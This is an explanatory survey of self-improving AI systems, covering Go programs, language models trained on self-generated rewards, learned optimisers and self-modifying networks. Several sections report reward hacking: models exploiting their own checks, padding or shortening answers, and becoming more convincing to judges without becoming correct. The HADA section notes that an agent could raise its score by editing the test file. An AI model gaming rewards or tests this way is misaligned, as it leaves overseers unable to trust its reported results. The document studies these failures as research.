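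People can also easily overestimate how close a program is to perfection. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes two top programs for the board game Awari that were thought to be almost perfect. A database of perfect play later showed that they chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. A complete database for Go is infeasible, but exact answers are known for some local problems. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems that programs have solved by proof, each about whether a group of stones can survive. With such proofs, researchers can check a player's moves against correct answers instead of measuring its results against other players.

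Handicap games also measure the difference between players in stones and points, which a long series of wins on equal terms would not do. In July 2026, the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, as 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). In the deciding game, the handicap put Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start, and he won by 11.5. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours. Three games are too few for a precise estimate of the difference.

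AlphaGo Zero's gains feed back into its training, because a stronger player produces better games to learn from. But its learning algorithm, including the loss, the search formula and the schedule for adjusting the weights, stays as people wrote it. Research on learned reinforcement learning rules tries to improve the algorithm too. When Silver and colleagues began the 40-day run, the new network started from random play again, and the 4.9 million games of the first run had not made the algorithm any better at learning. The researchers carried over only a set of search parameters, which they had retuned using the network from the first run.

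## Can a language model improve by judging its own answers?

The rules of Go determine who won a game, but no such rules determine whether an essay is good, and even a mathematics problem needs someone to supply the answer. A language model that trains on its own work therefore needs another source for its score. Most such systems use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely in future. They differ mainly in how much the reward depends on anything outside the model.

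### Four sources of reward

Running a program is the check that depends least on the model's own judgment. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes Absolute Zero, a system in which a model makes up programming tasks and then tries to solve them. The system runs code to get the correct results and rewards the model when its solution passes a test against them. No person supplies the tasks or the answers, but the system still has a reference check because the model's judgment of its code doesn't affect what the code does. However, a program may pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers, and a task that is easy to check may not be worth learning.

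R-Zero relies on a majority vote instead. One copy of the model writes problems, a second copy answers each problem several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The reward for an answer y to a question x is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ is the most common of the } N \text{ sampled answers}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The copy that writes problems gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident, which serves the same purpose as POET's limits on difficulty. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) applies the voting reward to existing questions without using their correct answers. These are often the same questions later used to test the model.

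A vote among a model's answers measures agreement, and the most common answer can be wrong. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, giving 42 four times, the correct answer 40 once, and eleven other wrong answers, none as common as 42. The vote rewards the four 42s and gives nothing to the correct answer. But it also gives nothing to the other eleven wrong answers, so 11 of the 16 rewards are right. *CoVerRL* (2026) cites this effect as a reason why voting can help even when the most common answer is wrong. The benefit fades as training makes the model's answers more alike, because fewer wrong answers lose the vote.

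A model can also be rewarded for its confidence, which requires no vote. One such reward is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or word fragment) in its answer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a reward of 0.35, while five give 0.59, so an answer can earn more just by being shorter. When He and colleagues trained a model this way, its answers became too brief. Two other rewards averaged the model's uncertainty over all the tokens, and the model learned to pad its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict.

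A language model can also train on its own judgments. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 method, a model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them, and trains to prefer the highest-scoring one over the lowest. This works for essays as well as arithmetic. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) warn in *J-Zero* that it can also reinforce the model's biases as a judge. For example, if the model overrates long answers, each round will train it to write longer ones, and its scores will rise as though the answers had improved.

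### When checking is easier than answering

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model may recognise a right answer that it failed to give. This is the usual reply to the objection that training a model on its own verdicts is circular. In the number puzzle Countdown, for example, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 88 from 2, 4, 6 and 25 may take several attempts, but it is easy to check that 25 × 4 − 6 × 2 = 88.

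He and colleagues trained two small models on 4,000 of these puzzles, using each model's own check of its solutions as the reward. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model found ways to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered. The true success rate kept rising, and both models did much better than when they were rewarded for confidence. The smaller model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts tried, but a version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. Countdown is a favourable case, though, because checking a solution takes only a few steps of arithmetic.

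Models check answers less reliably on problems they cannot solve. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, for example by reversing a condition in code. Google's Gemini 3 Flash tried to repair each answer, once unaided and once with feedback that explained the fix. It then had to choose between two repairs by a smaller model, only one of which had worked. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed unaided, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had fixed only with the feedback. Some errors may be hard both to notice and to fix, so this doesn't prove that one weakness causes the other. But it suggests that a model judges its own answers least reliably on the problems from which it has most to learn.

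### How a vote can teach something new

The majority answer is by definition the one that a model already gives most often, so it is not obvious how training on it could add any knowledge. He and colleagues analyse what would happen if training fully optimised the reward after each vote. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β set the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. The new probability is

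$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct. Real training moves in the same direction, but only part of the way each round. He et al. call this sharpening. They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward, and training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct in only three cases.

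Yet training on majority votes can do more than sharpen a model towards its original majority answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point to TTRL's results with a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before training, the majority vote over 64 answers was correct on 66.4% of the problems. After training, it was correct on 85.2%, and the model's single answers were correct more than 66.4% of the time on average. Sharpening towards the original majority answers could not have raised either figure above 66.4%.

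Wilson and colleagues explain the gain by the way training combines problems. Each update adds up the changes that a whole batch of problems calls for and applies the total to weights that all the problems share. A problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in its answer, so a wrong vote barely affects the problem it came from. What matters is whether the errors from different problems add up. For B changes of typical size s, with an average alignment of ρ̄ between pairs, the size of the total is given by

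$$\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \right\rVert^2 = B s^2\left(1 + (B-1)\bar{\rho}\right)$$

The total of 256 errors is 16 times as large as one error if they point in unrelated directions (ρ̄ = 0), and 256 times as large if they all point the same way (ρ̄ = 1).

To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted some of the rewards based on the true answers. Reversing 20% at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. They then reversed the same share by a rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The cosine between the corrupted and true updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true one. Errors from majority votes behaved like the random ones in all five models they examined. A vote should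 therefore work worst where a model has a widespread misconception, because the model then repeats the same mistake across many problems.

Training on true answers still worked better. After 20 updates, the model that Wilson and colleagues trained on majority votes had improved from 74.7% to 77.2% on MATH-500 when scored on its majority answer, while a copy trained on true answers reached 84.5%. The gap was much smaller for single answers, where accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with true answers. Training on votes had mostly taught the model to answer on the first try as it would previously have answered by majority vote.

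Chance also affects what the model learns about each question. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that when two answers start close together, random variation in a few early votes can determine which one wins. In one of their simulations, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. In their training runs, they treated a question as settled once one answer reached a probability of 95%. They continued training on 1,792 settled questions, and no other answer overtook the winner on any of them.

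### How long the gains last

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority voting as the reward. At first, the model did as well on three competition benchmarks as a copy trained on true answers, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising, which is reward hacking. They tried five internal rewards and adjusted four training settings, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings they found, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

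The time before collapse varies between models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that prolonged training on internal rewards harmed every model tested except one that specialises in mathematics. That model remained stable when the reward came from majority voting, but collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence. In tests by He and colleagues under deliberately harsh settings, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. The models that lasted longer also gained more from training on true answers, so the time to collapse seems to reflect how good the model was to begin with.

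He and colleagues' model avoided the collapse when trained on 128 problems or fewer, staying stable for all 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. The model improved on other problems even when they trained it on 32 problems for which almost every initial majority answer was wrong. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without altering its behaviour much elsewhere. This makes voting suitable for adapting a model to one short list of questions, but a system meant to keep improving will need new problems.

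Wilson and colleagues' measurements suggest a possible reason why errors that cancel within a batch might still cause trouble later. The errors in nine successive updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 with one another, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. They therefore accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but the runs were too short to show whether this leads to collapse.

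Stopping before the collapse requires knowing when to stop. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) halted each run at its highest accuracy on a validation set, a separate group of problems. The reward was internal, so the correct answers to those problems did not train the model, but the choice of which version to keep depended partly on this outside information.

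### Convincing the judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested what a model learns from its verdicts on its own answers. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. To audit the verdicts, Zhou compared them with the correct answers on 1,319 separate problems.

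Before training, the judge accepted 72% of the answers, although only 21% of all the answers were correct. After training, it accepted 94%, and accuracy was 20%. The judge was far too lenient from the start, and training widened the gap between its acceptance rate and the actual accuracy from 51 to 74 percentage points.

The size of this gap depends on three quantities. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Its pass rate p is made up of correct answers it accepts and wrong answers it accepts:

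$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives

$$p - a = (1-a)f - am \le 1 - a$$

The inequality holds because f cannot exceed 1 and the product am cannot be negative. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. If the model's accuracy is 20%, the gap is 0.72 − 0.01 = 0.71. No judge could produce a gap above 0.8 at that accuracy. If the accuracy is 90%, the same judge produces a gap of only 0.045, because there are few wrong answers to accept.

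Zhou's results follow this pattern. When the model could reason before answering, its initial accuracy on a related set of problems was 84%, and the gap after training was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, its initial accuracy was 89% and the gap was −0.041, so the judge was slightly too strict. The danger is greatest on problems that a model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where it has the most room to improve.

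As a control, Zhou repeated the training but rewarded the model for matching the correct answer. The gap changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by three points, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval and not from the training method.

The new errors also misled judges that had taken no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
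|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

Using the unanimous panel as the reward did not help. The model learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that they accepted rose from 41% to 73%. However, when Zhou repeated the main experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

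The gap between a judge's pass rate and the true rate can grow without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and picked one that the model's own judge approved. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true rate by 20 percentage points when there was one program to choose from and by 59 points when there were 16, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. More candidates gave the judge more chances to wrongly approve one, as in the loop that accepted worthless changes because of lucky scores.

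Zhou fixed this by making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. On a subset of 128 problems, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. The prompt that produced the higher figure had already told the judge to solve the problem itself, so that instruction alone was not enough. A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems.

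This repair works when the judge can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% in the restricted format, so its own solutions were nearly as good as an answer key. When Zhou tried the repair on programming problems with a weaker judge that got most of them wrong, the judge's gap over 16 candidates grew from 0.588 to 0.637. When Zhou used the repaired verdict as the training reward in mathematics, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy barely changed.

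### Training the judge as well

Zhou's repair requires answers that can be compared exactly, so it doesn't work for essays or travel plans. J-Zero, a system by Chu and colleagues, is designed to improve the judge on such open-ended tasks without relying on the judge's own scores. It has three models: a Challenger, a Solver and the judge. The Challenger writes tasks and gets a higher reward when the judge gives the Solver's responses low scores. The Solver trains to raise those scores. The judge then learns from pairs of responses ranked by how the system produced them.

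In one kind of pair, the Solver and the Challenger respond to the same task, and the Solver's response counts as better because only the Solver has been trained to respond well. In the other kind, the Challenger divides a task into three to five parts, such as transport, hotels and daily activities for a travel plan. The Solver completes each part, and the Challenger combines the results into a response that counts as better than the Solver's direct attempt at the whole task.

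The judge J gives each response a score. If y⁺ is the supposedly better response to task x and y⁻ the other, training reduces

$$-\log \sigma\big(J(x,y^+) - J(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as the Elo formula does with α set to 1. The loss is 0.31 if the judge scores the better response one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower, so training pushes the two scores towards the supposed order.

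The supposed order is sometimes wrong. Chu and colleagues had an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the responses. It rated the Solver's response above the Challenger's in 87.9% of the pairs at first and in about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. It rated the combined response above the direct one in only 21.1% of the pairs in the first round and in fewer than half until the fourth, but in 70 to 80% later. By the outside model's ratings, much of the judge's training data in the early rounds therefore ranked the worse response higher. The pairs based on the models' roles were most reliable in those rounds.

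Chu and colleagues compared J-Zero with R-Zero and with G-Zero, which has no judge and trains the Solver on pairs made with the help of the Challenger's hints. They also ran J-Zero with its judge frozen. These are the average scores with Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
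| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds. J-Zero with a frozen judge improved about as much as the full version for about three rounds and then levelled off, while the full version improved through all ten rounds. The full version's judge also became more accurate on RM-Bench, a separate test of judges. Its accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, and from 85.1% to 89.9% on difficult pairs, where the worse response has the more elaborate style.

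J-Zero's judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model that had learned to score responses outside the loop. The version with a frozen judge gained 7.8 points on checkable tasks, compared with 9.5 for the full version, and 6.8 points on open-ended tasks, compared with 11.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against a good judge that someone else had built, which R-Zero and G-Zero did not have. Letting the judge learn accounts for the rest, and for the gains in later rounds.

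Chu and colleagues also used the evaluation benchmarks for selection, stopping each method when its average score began to fall and reporting the best version before the decline. Other language models graded the open-ended tasks, so some of the gain on those tasks may reflect preferences the judges share, a risk Zhou's experiments demonstrated. J-Zero improved much less when it started from a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gaining 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones.

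Still, J-Zero comes closer to recursive self-improvement than a loop with a fixed judge. As the Solver gets better at the parts of a task, the combined responses improve, and the judge learns from them to recognise work that the Solver cannot yet produce in one attempt. The researchers' procedure for making the pairs and updating the models does not change.

### Accurate scores without better play

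A model may judge its work correctly and still fail to improve. *S³Gym* (2026) tests this with seven text-based games, including Minesweeper, Tetris and Snake. A model practises on a lenient version of a game and predicts the reward for each move without seeing the true reward. It then plays a stricter version, using either a full record of its experience or a summary in its own words.

Across seven models and 116,117 moves, the accuracy of these predictions varied widely. The models correctly predicted whether a move had earned anything 88% of the time in Plants vs. Zombies, but only about half the time in the chess task. The high figures are partly due to the many moves that earn nothing, which are easy to predict.

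More accurate scoring was not followed by more improvement. The correlation between the models' agreement with the game during a stretch of practice and their gain at the next evaluation was −0.010. The correlation between the size of their scoring errors and that gain was −0.018. Each evaluation averaged only three games, so chance strongly affected the measured gains and could have hidden a modest relationship. Some failures also have a more direct explanation. The advice in GPT-4o's summary for Snake was to move towards food while avoiding walls and the snake's own body, which is sound but doesn't determine which way to turn on a particular board.

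The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on its practice games, keeping the moves it had rated highly and dropping or correcting the others. Over 19 rounds, its score in a game about trust and cheating rose from 0 to as high as 30, but averaged 8.7. In Minesweeper, Tetris and an arithmetic game, its score stayed at zero. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first round of training and never recovered.

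## What do systems that learn how to learn optimise?

AlphaGo Zero learned to play better Go, and J-Zero's judge learned to grade more accurately, but neither changed the human-written procedure that turned its experience into new weights. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is meant to improve that procedure. It uses two loops. The inner loop learns a single task, such as recognising handwritten digits, by following a learning rule. The outer loop changes the rule so that the inner loop gets better results across many tasks.

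Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, write this as an optimisation problem with two levels. Let w stand for the adjustable settings of the rule and θᵢ for the weights of the network that learns task i. A simplified version is then

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L_i\big(\theta_i^{N}(w)\big), \qquad \theta_i^{t+1} = \theta_i^{t} - U\big(\nabla \ell_i(\theta_i^{t});\, w\big)$$

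The formula on the right is the inner loop. At each of N steps, it computes the gradient ∇ℓ, which shows how the loss would change with each weight, and the rule U turns the gradient into a change to the weights. The formula on the left is the outer loop, which searches for the w that gives the lowest average loss L after training, across M tasks. In ordinary gradient descent, w is a single number, the step size, and U multiplies the gradient by it.

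### Tuning a step size

Suppose there are two tasks, each of which consists of moving a number x from 1 to 0. In the shallow task the loss is ½x² and the gradient is x. In the steep task the loss is 2x² and the gradient is 4x. Each step multiplies x by 1 − w in the shallow task and by 1 − 4w in the steep one, so the average loss after N steps is

$$\bar{L}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(1-w)^{2N} + 2(1-4w)^{2N}\right]$$

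| Step size w | Shallow task only, 1 step | Both tasks, 1 step | Both tasks, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.0008 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 3.5 billion |

A different step size does best in each column. A step size of 1 solves the shallow task in one step, but in the steep task it overshoots and triples the distance from 0 at every step. A step size of 0.25 solves the steep task in one step but is slow on the shallow one. With 0.4, the distance shrinks to 60% of its previous value at each step in both tasks, so the average loss is higher than with 0.25 at first but lower from the fourth step onwards.

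An outer loop that trains on both tasks for ten steps might start with a step size of 0.25 and try 0.24 and 0.26. The average loss is 0.00103 at 0.24 and 0.00061 at 0.26, so the loop would raise the step size and keep moving towards 0.4. With one-step training, it would settle near 0.26. Whoever chooses the tasks and the training length therefore influences which rule counts as better, even if the outer loop does all the tuning.

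The choice of loss matters too. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) compares rules that the outer loop selected for low loss on the training data with rules it selected for low loss on separate validation data. The rules selected on training data reduced the training loss faster than existing methods but did poorly on test data.

### VeLO and its 4,000 chip-months

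An optimiser is the part of a learning rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimiser, scales each step using running averages of past gradients. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a neural network, so w becomes the set of that network's weights.

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned optimiser with two parts. For each block of weights in the network being trained, a recurrent network takes summary statistics, along with the current loss and the fraction of training completed, and sets the parameters of a tiny network. The tiny network has two hidden layers of four units each. It takes the recent gradients of one weight and outputs the change to that weight. Because it handles each weight separately, VeLO can train networks of many different sizes.

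The outer loop generated its tasks at random, drawing on image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and other learned optimisers. It tried random variations of VeLO's weights, used each variation to train networks to completion, and shifted the weights towards the variations that gave a lower final training loss. This took about four weeks on up to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

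Different tasks have losses on different scales, so the researchers could not just average them. They scaled each task's contribution to the same length, which gave every sampled task equal influence, and sampled quick tasks more often to save computation. These choices weight the tasks, much as the earlier example weighted mathematics and recall. The researchers also deliberately targeted only the final loss, which produced better-trained networks than targeting the average loss during training. With VeLO, however, the loss sometimes stalled or rose partway through training, then fell sharply just before the end, so someone who compared optimisers at the halfway point might reject it.

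On a benchmark of 83 small tasks, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned step size on every task, and more than four times faster on about half of them. Without any tuning, VeLO beat the best of 1,000 settings of another hand-designed optimiser on more than 85% of the tasks. It did well on some kinds of network it had not been trained on, but fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement learning test, VeLO trained a simulated four-legged robot only to stand still. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that changing the mix of tasks in a benchmark could make any optimiser appear the strongest.

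Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO against five hand-designed optimisers on four larger workloads. It reached the lowest training loss on only one, predicting the properties of molecules. In Metz and colleagues' tests, that was the only workload of six on which VeLO did worse than tuned Adam. Rezk and colleagues left the competing optimisers at their default settings, so the tuning budget probably explains some of the difference between the two studies' results. On an image workload, VeLO's training loss was more than twice Adam's, but its validation loss was the lowest of any optimiser tested.

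They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because a user has to specify how long training will last. With this length set to the full number of steps, VeLO met the training target for molecules but missed the one for advertising data. With it set to 75% of that number, VeLO did the reverse.

Later learned optimisers need much less training. *Celo2* (2026) reports that its optimiser beat VeLO on large tasks, including a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, after orders of magnitude less outer training. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) used only four small image tasks for outer training, and its optimiser beat well-tuned AdamW, a variant of Adam, on every task tested. But the human-designed optimiser Muon achieved the lowest validation loss on the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

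### Optimisers that train themselves

An outer loop needs its own optimiser, which could itself be learned. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) describes using a finished learned optimiser to train new ones from scratch. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) went further. They started with ten random networks and used no hand-designed optimiser at any stage.

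The networks in this population trained one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks, such as classifying images and modelling text. It kept the weights of the better one, together with the optimiser that had been training it. Half the time, it then assigned a different member of the population as the trainer. It selected on the average normalised loss during training, which measured how well an optimiser trained ordinary networks. The system did not separately score how well an optimiser trained other optimisers, but one that did this well would tend to survive alongside those it had improved.

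Progress was slow at first, because random optimisers were training random optimisers, and some runs diverged. After several days, the population had caught up with a version of Adam that used one fixed step size for all tasks. Outer training then sped up, and the best optimisers eventually beat Adam even when its step size was tuned for each task. This is a feedback loop, since the later optimisers improved the population faster than the earlier ones had.

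The run lasted ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores. Metz and colleagues do not say how long they expect the acceleration to last. They tested the optimisers on the kinds of task used to select them, so the results are not an independent check. They also did not run the same outer training with Adam for comparison. The procedure for comparing and replacing members of the population stayed fixed throughout.

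Nearly two years later, the *VeLO* team tried to repeat VeLO's outer training with VeLO itself as the outer optimiser. The loss fell at first, but training diverged after 500 iterations. The new optimiser matched tuned Adam on more than half of the tasks but did not improve beyond that. VeLO did keep improving an older, simpler kind of learned optimiser. In a smaller experiment, using four times as many examples per step made training more stable, which suggests that noisy gradients were part of the problem. An optimiser can evidently be very good at training ordinary networks without being good at training its successor, and the score used to train VeLO mostly measured the former.

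### Reinforcement learning rules that invent their own targets

A reinforcement learning agent usually learns to predict something its designers consider useful, such as the total reward it can expect after each action. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) examined whether a system could discover alternatives to such predictions. The learning rule it discovered on simple tasks, including grid worlds, transferred to Atari video games.

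DiscoRL, published in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), is a much larger version. Each agent produces probabilities for its actions and a set of extra predictions that have no meaning at the start. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and sets targets for the probabilities and predictions. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The outer loop estimates how changing the meta-network would have affected the agents' rewards, and changes it in the direction estimated to raise them.

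The system therefore invents the quantities that its agents learn to predict. Some of these predictions identified upcoming large rewards, and others indicated how uncertain the agent's future choices would be. But the outer loop selects for these predictions only to the extent that they help agents earn more reward, and each game's designers decided what earns a reward.

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and tested it on two unfamiliar collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to discover Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were new to both. They report that DiscoRL beat or competed with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that more numerous and varied training games produced better rules. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes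 Disco103 as matching or surpassing human-designed rules of one common type on Atari, ProcGen and Crafter. Only the Crafter result tests transfer, because the training set for Disco103 included Atari and ProcGen.

Results are more mixed under conditions further from the original training. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used Disco103 to train small agents on six games, including four Atari games in which the agents read the console's memory instead of the screen. DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015, scored higher on four of the six games. This does not refute the original results, because Disco103 was discovered using larger agents that learned from images and trained for much longer.

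In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested how Disco103 adapts when the effects of an agent's actions suddenly reverse in a simple game of catch. It seemed to recover better than DQN, but that advantage disappeared when both could store the same amount of past experience. Luo proposes that future searches for learning rules should score abilities such as adaptation directly, since an average over benchmarks can hide them.

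Gaspard's own experiment replaced the games with random neural networks. One network determined how each game's state changed, a second assigned a preferred action to every state, and a third scored the resulting state. Agents lost points for departing from the preferred action and gained or lost points according to that score. Success at these games had no practical use, but Gaspard kept only those where an existing algorithm could learn to beat simple patterns of play.

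After discovery on 16 such games, the rule trained better agents than its random starting version did on all six human-designed games. In the Atari game Seaquest, the average score rose from 75 to 189. DQN scored higher on all six games, including 389 on Seaquest, and Gaspard ran the discovery process only once. Still, the result suggests that optimising an outer score can improve a learning rule even if the score doesn't measure anything people want, as long as raising it requires agents to learn.

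### Networks that rewrite their own weights

DiscoRL keeps the learner and the learning rule in separate networks. In a self-referential network, the same weights do both jobs. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built one around a weight matrix W that changes after every input:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar{v}_t)\otimes\phi(k_t)$$

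Besides its answer to the input, the matrix W outputs a key k, a query and a learning rate β. The vector v̄ is what W currently returns for the key, and v is what it returns for the query. The update moves W's response to the key towards v, by an amount that depends on β. The function φ rescales the key, and ⊗ multiplies two vectors into a matrix of changes. Since W produces every term in the update, changing W also changes how it will modify itself next.

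In one test, the network learned to classify handwritten characters from a few labelled examples, and then the images switched to photographs. It classified 53.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 50.4% for a similar network in which the part that generates updates stayed fixed. The matrix still needs initial values, and Irie and colleagues trained these using ordinary gradient descent over many tasks, so the outer loop optimised the starting point instead of the update rule.

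Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to remove that loop as well. Their method starts with a random self-referential network, lets it change its own weights without an outside formula while it acts in an environment, and adds the result to a collection. It then picks a network from the collection to run next, and is more likely to pick those that have earned more reward per step.

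The networks learned to choose a lever that always pays over one that never does after about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, was just as fast. The self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing on a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that selection had favoured networks with better ways of modifying themselves, because those networks tend to have more successful descendants. The tasks were very small, and the best networks balanced the pole for only about 100 steps.

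This removes the hand-designed outer optimiser but keeps an outer measure. Average reward still determines which networks get more running time, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their method counts as a minimal meta-optimiser after all. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) similarly moves the source of mutations inside the network, but that alone does not determine which variants should survive. *Nested Learning* (2025) presents a model that learns its own update algorithm, and each added level is another optimisation problem.

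### An agent that edits the optimiser and its own instructions

The outer loop can also search over program code, as in AutoML-Zero and the search that produced the Lion optimiser. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used language models for this search in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*. Their system, HADA, starts with a simple learnable optimiser, in which a small neural network adjusts two settings of an evolutionary search. A task agent edits the optimiser's code. A hyper agent edits the task agent's instructions and can also edit its own.

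HADA runs each new optimiser on a set of mathematical functions and scores how much of the distance to the best possible value it covers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{f_0 - f_T}{f_0 - f^*}$$

Here f₀ is the starting value, f_T is the best value found and f* is the known minimum. An optimiser that reduces the value from 100 to 20 when the minimum is 0 scores 0.8. The system stores every version in a tree and uses each version's score and number of descendants to choose which one to modify next.

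In a run of 100 steps, most of the gain came from two jumps. At step 4, the score rose from 0.877 to 0.920 after the hyper agent told the task agent to replace the underlying search algorithm. At step 63, it rose from 0.918 to 0.971 after the hyper agent instructed itself to check past edits for real novelty and suggested adding local search. After longer training, the final optimiser averaged 0.967 on 16 functions, compared with 0.894 for the best existing method.

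The size of this improvement depends heavily on how it is expressed. The score is 8% higher, but the remaining distance to the optimum is 69% smaller. Yu and colleagues report a gain of 121.7%, calculated by measuring both methods from the weakest competitor's score.

The small neural network was not trained on the 16 functions, but HADA used test scores during the search to decide which versions to build on, so the final score is not an independent check. Yu and colleagues' comparisons on other problems, including drone route planning, come closer to one, and HADA's optimiser generalised well there. They also list the testing procedure among the project files that the agents edit, so an agent could raise the score by changing the test unless something protects that file.

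HADA's score selects optimisers, but it does not select the agents' instructions in the same way. In the published pseudocode, the tree stores versions of the optimiser, while each new set of instructions simply replaces the last. The hyper agent sees the scores when it decides what to change, but a revision stays until the hyper agent makes another, even if the next optimiser is worse. This is a partial exception to the pattern in meta-learning. DiscoRL generates its agents' targets and Kirsch and Schmidhuber's networks generate their own updates, but in both cases reward determines which ones are kept. HADA does not separately test changes to its improver, and the rise in the optimiser's score cannot show whether those changes made it a better improver or whether the original instructions would have done as well in 100 attempts.

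## Can programs discover better programs without a scoring function?

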